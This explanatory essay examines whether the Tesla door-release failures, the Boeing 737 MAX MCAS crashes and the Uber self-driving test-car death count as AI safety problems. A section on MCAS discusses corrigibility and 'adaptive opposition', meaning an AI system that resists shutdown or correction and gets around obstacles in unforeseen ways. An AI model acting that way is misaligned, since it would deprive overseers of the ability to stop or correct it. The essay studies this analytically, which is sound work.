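In an older car, the handle pulls a rod or cable that releases the latch. In an electrically powered door, the handle or button is a switch. It sends a signal to a controller, which sends current to a small motor that releases the latch. The current comes from a low-voltage battery, usually 12 volts, which is separate from the large battery that drives an electric car's wheels. If the low-voltage battery runs down, the doors may not open even when the large battery has plenty of charge.

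Each step can fail. A crash can cut the wiring, so the signal never arrives, or knock out the low-voltage supply, so the controller and the motor both stop. The battery can also run down with age while the car is parked. In all these cases, pressing the button does not open the door.

The backup is a mechanical release that needs no power. In the front of a Tesla, it is a lever beside the window switches. Scientific American's *Tesla’s electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* points out that passengers may not recognise the lever because they normally use the button. The owner's manual for the 2022 Model 3 advises people to use the lever only when necessary, such as when the car has no power. A driver who follows that advice may pull it for the first time in an emergency.

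People in the back can be worse off. The 2022 Model 3 has no mechanical release on its rear doors. In the Model Y, according to International Business Times' *Tesla Recalls Nearly 3 Million Cars in China Over Hidden Door Handles*, rear passengers have to remove a cover inside the door pocket and pull a cable. Someone outside has no mechanical release and has to connect a separate 12-volt supply to two points on the car's exterior before the handles will work.

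### Nine complaints and fifteen deaths

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into the 2021 Model Y in September 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), its summary of the case, covers an estimated 174,290 cars and nine complaints, or about one for every 19,000 cars. Typically, parents could not reopen the door after getting out to fetch a child from the back seat or just after putting one there. Four of them reported breaking a window. None had seen a low-battery warning, and repair invoices showed that mechanics later replaced the low-voltage battery.

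None of the nine complaints involved an injury, but a small child in a hot car may be unable to reach or work the release inside. NHTSA limited the inquiry to opening the doors from outside, because people could open them manually only from inside. Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules* listed the inquiry as still open in July 2026.

The deaths come from a different set of events, in which a Tesla crashed and caught fire and the occupants or their rescuers could not open its doors. *Tesla faces NHTSA probe over Model 3 emergency door handles* (Hull, 2025) reports a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 15 deaths in a dozen such incidents over ten years. Some people narrowly survived similar crashes. Alijah Arenas, a college basketball recruit, could not open the doors of his burning Cybertruck after he hit a tree. *Tesla under investigation after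 parents say faulty door handles trapped their kids* (Condon and Chapman, 2025) reports that he kept himself alive by pouring water over himself from a bottle.

In several cases, people survived the impact, could not get out, and were then killed or seriously injured by the fire, according to Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules After Deaths* (2026). These cases are good evidence that the hazard is real, though they don't give a rate. Working doors might not have saved all 15 people in Bloomberg's figure, since a crash violent enough to start a fire can also kill or disable someone directly. The figure also doesn't include a comparison with ordinary cars, whose doors can jam when the frame bends.

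Other companies besides Tesla have the problem. Michigan Public (2026) reported that NHTSA was investigating an electronic or battery fault that affected door handles on the Dodge Journey, and that the agency had influenced recalls of Ford and Fisker vehicles over electronic handles.

### Why NHTSA turned down the Model 3 petition

In November 2025 Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, asked NHTSA to investigate the mechanical door release in the 2022 Model 3. He said his car had lost power and caught fire after a head-on collision in 2023. He did not know where the release was, so he climbed into the back and kicked out a window. In his petition, he called the release "hidden, unlabeled, and not intuitive to locate". NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) for the Model 3 presents those words as the petition's claim, although some news reports attributed them to the regulator.

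NHTSA denied the petition in July 2026 for reasons given in its *ODI Resume* (2026). The agency had found one complaint about a concealed and unlabelled release among about 179,000 cars, and it concerned Clouse's own car. The owner's manual explained how to use the lever and pictured it, although the lever in the picture had no label either.

Clouse had also argued that the design broke Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 206, which sets requirements for locks, latches and hinges to stop doors from flying open and throwing people out in a crash. NHTSA replied that the standard does not cover the position or labelling of an emergency release. In its formal notice, NHTSA (2026) concluded that further investigation was unlikely to find a safety defect.

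In the same document, NHTSA warns that a concealed or hard-to-find release could prevent someone from escaping a crash or fire, and that this could result in severe injury or death. The agency granted a separate petition, from a Californian engineer, for a rule that would require "a robust and obvious door egress system" in all vehicles.

The figures of one complaint and 15 deaths measure different things. NHTSA counted complaints in its own databases about one feature of one model year, while Bloomberg counted deaths across Tesla's whole range. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces US Auto Safety Investigation Over Door Handles* (2025) mentions another Bloomberg figure, of more than 140 complaints to NHTSA since 2018 about Tesla doors that stuck or otherwise malfunctioned. Complaints are also a poor measure of whether people can find a lever that they need only in an emergency, because most owners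 never have to look for it and those who die looking for it can't file a complaint.

A defect investigation could have led to a recall of cars already on the road, whereas a new standard would apply to future ones, according to Electrek. Granting the petition only starts the process, and NHTSA may still decide against a rule. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Claims Journal that he did not expect manufacturers to have to comply before 2030. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of another safety group, told Scientific American that some vehicle rules had taken up to 15 years. In May 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would require NHTSA to write a rule, but neither chamber had passed it when the agency announced its decision.

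### Tesla's response and China's rule

Hull cites a Bloomberg report that people told Elon Musk about possible safety problems while Tesla was developing the Model 3, and that he insisted on electric doors with manual releases as the backup. In September 2025, days after NHTSA opened the Model Y inquiry, Tesla's design chief, Franz von Holzhausen, said the company was working on combining the electronic and manual releases in one button. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Redesigning Door Handles That Drew Safety Scrutiny* (2025), he thought this would be more intuitive in "a panic situation". Tesla did not respond to requests for comment on NHTSA's decision in July 2026.

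China went further with its national standard GB 48001-2026, which requires a mechanical release both inside and outside every door except the tailgate, as China Daily's *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard* reports. The central requirement is that the doors open without power, though news stories often call the standard a ban on hidden handles. The inside handle must be clearly visible from the seat and no more than 30 centimetres from the edge of the door, according to All About Industries' *China's Authorities Issue Standard for Retractable Vehicle Door Handles*, and a large symbol must mark it.

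The standard is final but not yet in force. Most of its requirements will apply to newly designed models from January 2027 and all of them from January 2028. Models already on sale must be changed by 2029, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). In October 2026 Potter, in *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles*, reported additional draft rules that would require carmakers to submit technical evidence for such designs and could lead to a halt in production. Europe may follow, as three committees of the European Parliament have backed a requirement for mechanical opening. The full Parliament is expected to vote on its negotiating position in December 2026, according to Dagens PS's *EU kan stoppa dolda dörrhandtag*.

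In August 2026 Tesla and eight other companies announced that they would recall about 4.3 million vehicles already on Chinese roads, 2.98 million of them Teslas, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* (2026). The Chinese regulator objected that the emergency handles were too similar in colour to the trim around them, as Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026) reported. Tesla's remedy is warning labels and a software update that lowers the windows after a collision. No carmaker had told NHTSA of plans for a similar recall in the United States.

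The regulators reached opposite conclusions about much the same design within a month. They differed over whether a release that works, but that people may not find, is a defect. They had no obvious disagreement about how the latch works or what happens when the power fails. An engineer could confirm that the lever opens the door, yet a passenger in a smoke-filled car could still fail to find it and get out. In systems engineering terms, the lever passes verification because it meets its specification, but it may fail validation because it may not work for the people who use it. This kind of fault can occur in a product without AI.

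### How engineers would rate the fault

Carmakers can use ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, to decide how much care such a fault deserves. Engineers first list hazardous events, each a malfunction combined with a situation. A latch that doesn't open when its button is pressed is a nuisance in a garage, but it can kill someone in a burning car. The engineers then rate each event on three scales.

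- **Severity** runs from 0, for no injuries, to 3, for injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
- **Exposure** runs from 0 to 4 and measures how often people are in the situation. It does not measure how often the part breaks.
- **Controllability** runs from 0 to 3 and measures whether the driver or someone else could still avoid the harm. A 1 means that at least 99% of people could, and a 3 means that fewer than 90% could. Higher numbers therefore mean less control.

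The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D. An event rated zero on any scale needs no level. Otherwise, the level in the standard's table depends only on the sum of the three ratings.

| Sum of the ratings | Required level |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | None beyond ordinary quality management |
| 7 | A |
| 8 | B |
| 9 | C |
| 10 | D |

A higher level requires more thorough analysis, testing and independent review. At level D, engineers also aim for fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation.

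The following ratings are illustrative and not Tesla's. Suppose a car catches fire after a crash and the latch does not respond. People could die, so severity is 3. Very few drivers experience such a fire, so exposure is 1. If many people could not get out in time, controllability is 3.

3 + 1 + 3 = 7, which gives level A

If the engineers judged the situation to be somewhat more common and raised exposure to 2, the sum would be 8 and the level would be B. A one-step change in the exposure rating, which depends partly on judgement, therefore changes how much work the latch needs.

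Engineers also have to rate the same latch for other situations, such as a child alone in a hot car with a flat battery. Severity is again 3. Exposure might be 3, because hot days with a child in the back are much more common than fires. Controllability might be 2, because most parents could break a window. The total is 8, or level B. The latch would have to meet the highest level required for any of its hazardous events, so the hot-car case could set the standard for the design, even though it is less dramatic than a fire.

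In ISO 26262, "controllability" means a person's ability to avoid the harm, whatever the machine is doing. A latch with no power can therefore get the worst possible controllability rating even though it is doing nothing. The term is easily confused with control over an AI system, which is the ability to stop or correct the system. Software that acts against its operator is a different problem, and the Boeing 737 MAX is a better example of it.

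The unlabelled lever also affects the controllability rating. If the engineers are allowed to count the lever as a way out, and a redesign makes it so obvious that 99% of people escape, controllability falls from 3 to 1. With exposure at 2, the sum for the fire falls from 8 to 6, and that event no longer requires an integrity level. The latch as a whole would still need level B, because a small child in a hot car may be unable to work even an obvious lever. If the engineers wrongly assume that people will find the lever, the calculation for the fire will give the same reassuring result. To test that assumption, they would have to put people in the seats, cut the power and time how long they take to get out. Ordinary crash tests do not do this, because they measure whether people survive the impact.

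Another possible mistake is to treat the loss of power and the need to escape as independent, when a crash can cause both. Suppose, with invented figures, that the power fails on one trip in 10,000 and that someone has to get out urgently on one trip in 100,000. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide on one trip in a billion. If half of the emergencies also cut the power, they coincide on one trip in 200,000, 5,000 times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is why a backup should not depend on the same power supply as the system it backs up.

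Tesla's window update in China also depends on power, because the windows are electric. It can help only if the car detects the collision and lowers the glass before the power fails. The labels work without power, but someone has to see and understand them, perhaps in the dark. Safety engineers usually prefer to remove a hazard by design and use warnings for the danger that remains. By that standard, China's rule for new cars is better than its remedy for old ones, and von Holzhausen's single button is better than a label if pressing it harder or further works the latch mechanically.

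ISO 26262 has a gap for door levers that are hard to find. It covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, and an unlabelled lever that still opens the door is not malfunctioning. Engineers could follow the standard for the motor and the controller and still leave passengers with a lever they can't find. Rules about the lever's visibility and position, such as China's, address that problem more directly.

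### What the definitions make of the door

All three definitions exclude the door fault because they cover only AI systems, and the door's controller has no AI. The narrow definition would also exclude it because the harm is too small. Otherwise, 15 deaths would be more than enough harm for the broad definition, and the engineering definition fits the method almost perfectly.

Excluding the door fault is most awkward for the broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field would prevent more harm, but a safer latch prevents harm whether or not the controller learns. They object that the projects in an even broader field would have nothing in common. That objection is reasonable, but it means that the boundary depends on the technology as well as on the harm.

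Suppose a carmaker trained a model on recordings from motion sensors and cabin cameras, and used it to detect crashes and unlock the doors. The model would infer an output from its input, so it would meet the OECD's definition of an AI system, and the broad and engineering definitions would now cover the door. The narrow one still would not, because a model that misjudges a crash is not escaping anyone's control. A small change in the software could be enough to turn ordinary automation into AI. If the window update recognises a collision by a fixed limit on deceleration, it is ordinary automation, but it would be AI if engineers had trained it on past crashes.

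The learned model could also fail in new ways. Even with every component working, it might mistake a slow rollover for a rough road and keep the doors locked, or mistake a pothole for a collision and unlock them at speed. ISO 26262 is a poor fit for such errors because nothing has broken. Carmakers have a companion standard, ISO 21448, for functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, so these failures are not entirely new to engineers.

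Even if an AI model controlled the doors, however, not every door failure would be an AI failure. If the model correctly decided to unlock the doors but the battery was dead, the people inside would still be trapped. One way to tell AI failures from other failures is to imagine replacing the model with a perfect one. If the harm would still happen, the cause is probably not the model, and the remedy is still a lever that people can find.

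That test can miss an indirect cause. Suppose the carmaker had removed the lever because the model did well in trials. A perfect model would not help anyone in a car with a flat battery, so the test would not count the model as a cause, even though the lever would still have been there without it.

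## The Boeing 737 MAX: simple software that overrode its pilots

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function kept moving part of the tail while the pilots tried to move it back. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn, but some people who worry about AI escaping human control have cited it as an example. The case is a good test of the third question, whether a system acts against attempts to stop it, and why.

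### What MCAS was for and how it worked

The 737 MAX is a version of an older airliner with larger engines in redesigned housings. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, these changes tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, or loses much of its lift. Boeing countered the nose-up tendency by changing the aircraft's shape and adding software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

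The final report on the first crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), gives two reasons Boeing needed MCAS. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pivots through about 17 degrees. Its position, called the trim, determines how hard a pilot has to push or pull on the control column to fly level. Pilots normally adjust the trim with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS adjusted it automatically, in four steps.

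1. A vane on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. The aircraft had one on each side and two flight control computers, each of which read the vane on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, so MCAS used only one sensor.
2. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle exceeded a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
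3. Once the angle had fallen far enough, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. If the pilots used their trim switches, MCAS stopped. Five seconds after they let go, it could start again if the measured angle was still too high.

The last step was based on the assumption that pilots who touched the switches would bring the aircraft fully back into trim. With a faulty sensor, this step meant that each correction by the pilots reset MCAS and allowed it to push the nose down again.

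On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally blocks any command that would move the stabiliser to lower the nose. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing also disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. The pilots could still disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches beside the thrust levers, then trim the aircraft by hand with a wheel.

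### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement was misaligned by about 21 degrees. The engineer said it had passed its installation test, but he had not recorded the values, and some photographs he offered as proof showed a different aircraft. American investigators and Boeing later ran the same test on a deliberately misaligned sensor, and the test detected the error.

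The crew that flew the aircraft to Jakarta that evening had the same problem as the crew that crashed. Their stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran throughout the flight. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain turned the cutout switches off and the movements stopped. When he turned them back on, the movements resumed almost at once, so he turned them off again for the rest of the flight. Afterwards he reported that the airspeed and altitude displays had disagreed, but he didn't mention the stick shaker or the switches.

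Flight 610 left Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. When the flaps came up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew lowered the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, but raised them about two minutes later. MCAS then activated 26 times in less than six and a half minutes, according to KNKT's timeline.

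For more than five minutes, the captain trimmed the nose back up after each activation and stayed near 5,000 feet. The first officer spent much of that time finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain then asked him to take over. The following figures from KNKT's timeline cover the last minute. A trim reading of 0 meant full nose-down, and the captain had usually kept it between 5 and 6.

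| Local time | MCAS nose-down movement | Trim reading afterwards | First officer's nose-up trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds |
| 6:31:53 | Until the recording ended | Not given | None |

Before the final activation, MCAS had moved the stabiliser for 23 seconds and the first officer had moved it back for 10. He was also pulling on the column with a force that rose from 65 to 93 pounds. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, and only for a short time and with two hands. The crew never used the cutout switches. All 189 people on board died.

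### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Boeing at first drew attention to Lion Air's maintenance and suggested that the pilots were at fault, according to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024). On 6 November Boeing sent all operators of the aircraft a bulletin warning that a false angle reading could push the nose down repeatedly until the crew deactivated the system. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, issued an emergency directive telling pilots in that situation to turn the cutout switches off and leave them off.

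On 10 March 2019 flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. The left sensor's reading soon jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. Five seconds after he let go of his trim switches, MCAS activated again. He fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and set them to cutout.

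This stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the pilots' trim switches while the nose was still too low. They had to keep pulling on the column, and according to the preliminary findings, trimming by hand did not work. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* adds that the engines stayed at take-off thrust and that the pilots eventually could not oppose the nose-down force. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up movements, which suggests that someone had turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died.

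The recorder showed four automatic nose-down commands but only three movements, as would happen if one command came while the motor was disconnected. The crew had therefore found the switch that stopped MCAS, but using it did not reverse the movements MCAS had already made.

The Ethiopian investigators' final report found that MCAS probably caused the crash by repeatedly commanding the nose down in response to a false angle reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB disputed parts of that report in 2022. It concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the angle sensor. It also called a finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had informed operators four months before the crash.

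### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In 2012 Boeing carried out a hazard assessment, in which engineers list possible failures and rate their effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how much further analysis the engineers must do, as with the ISO 26262 ratings for cars. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", so it did not have to analyze how each part could fail. KNKT concluded that such an analysis could have revealed that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

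The rating depended on how the pilots would react. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would notice the movement, respond within three seconds and trim the aircraft back. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would remember the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes the cutout switches.

Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a false angle reading, so the stick shaker did not activate and the pilots got no warnings about airspeed or altitude. On the real flights, the crews had to divide their attention among all of these alerts at once. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

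Boeing had intended all MAX aircraft to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the delivered software showed the warning only if the airline had bought an optional angle display. About 20% of airlines had bought it, and Lion Air was not among them. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

In 2016, during development, Boeing increased the maximum stabiliser movement for one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speed. The rating stayed at "major". One passage in KNKT's report describes a simulator evaluation of the larger movement, but another says that Boeing never simulated it.

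Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations, and decided that they were no worse than one because pilots would correct each of them. Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing never considered this scenario in simulator tests. The reasoning is correct only if the corrections are complete. If each activation moves the stabiliser by *m* degrees and the pilots move it back by *c*, then after *n* activations

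total error = *n* × (*m* − *c*)

When *c* equals *m*, the error stays at zero however often MCAS activates. If *m* is 2.5 and *c* is 2, the error after five activations is 2.5 degrees, the same as after one uncorrected activation.

Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it works only if both sensors agree, which makes a false activation less likely. If a false reading still triggers it, it activates only once, and the pilots can always overcome its effect with the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

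The new design gives priority to the pilots, which could be a mistake if they misjudged a real stall. The choice still seems right for MCAS, because it was meant to improve handling and the aircraft can fly without it.

### Leveson's theory of accidents

MCAS did what its specification required in both crashes, so a search for broken parts would find little besides a bad sensor. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory of accidents that covers more than broken parts. In a 2011 presentation, she observed that the standard methods of hazard analysis were 50 to 75 years old and assumed that accidents come from component failures. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its software was designed to block reverse thrust in flight. Nothing had broken, but on the wet runway the software registered the aircraft as still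 airborne and blocked reverse thrust when the pilots needed it.

In Leveson's theory, safety is a control problem. Every system must stay within certain limits, such as a minimum height above the ground, and an accident happens when its controllers don't adequately enforce them. These controllers include software, pilots, companies and regulators. Each relies on a model of what it controls and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. If the model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even if every part works.

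The following table applies this idea to flight 610. It is an illustration and not Leveson's own analysis.

| Controller | What it controlled | False assumption |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | The stabiliser | The left sensor gives the true angle |
| Flight crew | The aircraft | The airspeed checklist covers the main problem |
| Maintenance staff | The aircraft's condition | The replacement sensor is correctly aligned |
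| Boeing | The design of MCAS | Pilots will correct any unwanted movement within seconds |
| FAA | Certification | Boeing's "major" rating is sound |

Feedback between the levels also failed when the previous captain's incomplete report left the mechanics and the next crew without information they needed. KNKT counted the incomplete report among nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the findings as a chain of events that began with Boeing but would not have ended in a crash without the other factors.

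This approach explains why a better sensor would not have been enough. Another sensor could have failed differently, as happened in Ethiopia, and Boeing's assumption about pilots would still have been wrong. The approach is less useful for deciding which failure mattered most, because investigators can usually find inadequate control at every level after an accident. The evening crew also survived with the same sensor, software and regulator.

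Leveson uses "control" much more broadly than people do in debates about AI. In her sense, every accident involves a loss of control, including one in which someone dies trapped behind a jammed car door. Her theory can therefore help people prevent AI accidents, but it does not distinguish them from other accidents.

### Opposing an operator and adapting to stay in operation

*Boeing 737 MAX MCAS as an agent corrigibility failure*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that MCAS fought its human handlers to reach its goal. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to change it or turn it off. The post concedes that MCAS would probably not have resisted a software update. The University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019) makes the milder claim that MCAS was autonomous in effect because it made decisions about stalls without involving the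 pilots, even though Boeing may never have thought of it as autonomous.

"Fought" fairly describes what the pilots experienced, but it can mean two kinds of opposition. A system opposes its operator in effect if its output works against what the operator is trying to do, as a stuck accelerator pedal does. Its opposition is adaptive if it responds to attempts to stop it by protecting its means of acting or finding another way to act.

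MCAS opposed its pilots in effect, but it had no model of them and no goal in the sense of an outcome that it could pursue by different means. When the evening crew disconnected the motor, MCAS had no rule for lowering the nose with another part of the aircraft and did not do so. It resumed when they reconnected the motor. The crew of flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times between its first and last activations, and both followed the same rule. Formal models of the incentive to avoid shutdown describe agents that compare being switched off with staying on, which MCAS did not do.

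MCAS did respond to the pilots, since their trim input started the five-second delay. Similarly, a thermostat responds to an open window by running the heater for longer. This kind of ordinary feedback compensates for a disturbance, whether from cold air or a person, but it does not protect the heater's power supply from someone who wants to disconnect it.

The disabled safeguard is a harder case. While MCAS was active, pulling back on the column no longer blocked its commands, so there was one fewer way to stop it. But this was a decision Boeing's engineers made before the aircraft flew, not something MCAS worked out for itself, and anyone with the design documents could have found it.

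Adaptation also does not require intelligence. Some computer viruses reinstall themselves from a hidden copy after a user deletes them, and a programmer can write every step of that in advance. Such a virus can recover only in the way its programmer provided. The concern about advanced AI is that it might get around obstacles in ways nobody listed, and a hazard analysis that depends on a complete list would then miss some of them.

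The difference affects what an off switch has to do. For MCAS, engineers needed a switch that crews would find in time, which the Lion Air crew lacked, and a way to recover from movements the software had already made, which the Ethiopian crew lacked. With an adaptive system, engineers would also have to ask whether the switch would still work when someone needed it.

### Which definitions include MCAS

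The engineering definition fits the methods that would have helped, and the deaths are more than enough for the broad definition, but both definitions require an AI system. MCAS applied a fixed rule to the angle of attack, speed, flap position and a few other inputs, so it is not AI on the natural reading of the OECD's definition. If detecting an approaching stall from a sensor counted as inference, so would a thermostat's detection of a cold room, and the definition would cover most automation. At least one database of AI incidents still includes the crashes.

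MCAS is harder for the narrow definition to exclude than the car door was, because the pilots certainly could not control this system. Supporters of the definition could reply that 346 deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe, but that would not exclude every simple system. A fixed rule that launched nuclear missiles after a false radar signal could kill millions without any intelligence.

The word "advanced" in the narrow definition would exclude both systems, but it needs to be defined. The most useful addition is adaptive opposition, meaning that the system must be able to use its own abilities to prevent people from stopping or correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar requirement, that a system be able to undermine human control. MCAS overrode the pilots on two flights, but it had no way to prevent regulators from grounding the whole fleet after the second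 crash.

With this addition, the narrow definition leaves simple automation to safety engineers, even where a mistake could be catastrophic. It also becomes harder to apply just by watching what a system does. In the last minute of flight 610, the pilots could not have told from the stabiliser's movements alone whether the software was adapting to them. They would have had to read the software's rules, or cut off the stabiliser's motor and watch what the software did next.

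## The Uber test-car death: a learned system inside ordinary engineering

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike MCAS or a door latch, the software had to infer what was around the car, and developers normally train such software on recorded examples. The crash is therefore a test case for whether a fault still belongs to safety engineering when part of the system has learned from data.

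### How the software predicted movement

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. The system used a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras to avoid collisions, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

1. It detected an object and measured its position.
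2. It labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
3. It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that was typical for its label. A vehicle, for example, would usually continue along its lane.
4. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the system changed the car's speed or direction.

Three rules weakened the third step. If an object's label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated it as a new object. The software gave "other" objects no goal and assumed they would stay where they were. It also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian.

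An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing the road about 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The system detected her when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or event |
|---|---|---|
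| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
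| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an emergency begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | None recorded | The operator turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each new label also cost it the information it needed to see where she was going, since it takes at least two positions to work out a velocity:

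velocity = change in position ÷ time between sightings

After the software changed an object's label, it had only one position for that object. It therefore recorded a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects that were standing still or travelling along the next lane.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The car covered about 19 metres in that second, and the operator got no alert until the delay ended. The software then checked whether the hardest braking it was allowed to use could prevent the collision. It could not, and the design did not permit hard braking just to make an impact less severe.

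Removing the delay would not have been enough. The software could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second squared, and it could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching the maximum therefore took

7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds

but only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. Uber later allowed the braking to increase four times as fast, which would have brought it down to about 23 mph. The seconds lost to the changing labels mattered more than the delay, because a car that starts braking four seconds earlier can stop.

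The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the test system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, reconstructed the crash on a closed course with a dummy and got similar results.

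The operator was the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up only one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash.

### Separating the learned fault from the others

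The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms, so the middle column of this table is partly inference. The last column gives the changes Uber made before it resumed testing in December 2018.

| Fault | Probable origin | Uber's change |
|---|---|---|
| Labels kept changing | Machine learning, perhaps with the way the software combined its sensors | Revised the software |
| Software discarded earlier positions | Design rule | Kept them when a label changed |
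| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Design rule | Added the goal |
| Delay, and no hard braking to soften a crash | Design rule | Removed both restrictions |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Design decision | Left it on and changed its own radar frequencies |
| One operator, whom supervisors rarely checked | Management | Used two operators and a camera that detects inattention |

Only the first fault clearly depends on learning. One way to judge its importance is to imagine replacing the model with a perfect one, as in the car-door case. A perfect classifier would have labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian throughout, and the software could then have predicted her crossing from her movement. By this test, her death was an AI failure.

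Suppose instead that the classifier had been just as bad, but the software had kept her earlier positions. A few seconds of tracking would have shown something moving at walking pace towards the car's lane, however the classifier labelled it. Volvo's braking or an attentive operator could also have prevented the crash. The classifier's errors were fatal because Uber had removed or weakened the safeguards against them.

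Uber had good reason to expect such errors. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators for this, but did not include such crossings among the pedestrian goals in its software.

The management faults were even more ordinary. Uber's test division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. It had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them, but supervisors seldom reviewed the videos from inside the cars. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

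Research on automation also shows that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. A better classifier could therefore have made the operator less attentive.

### Does the crash need a theory of alignment?

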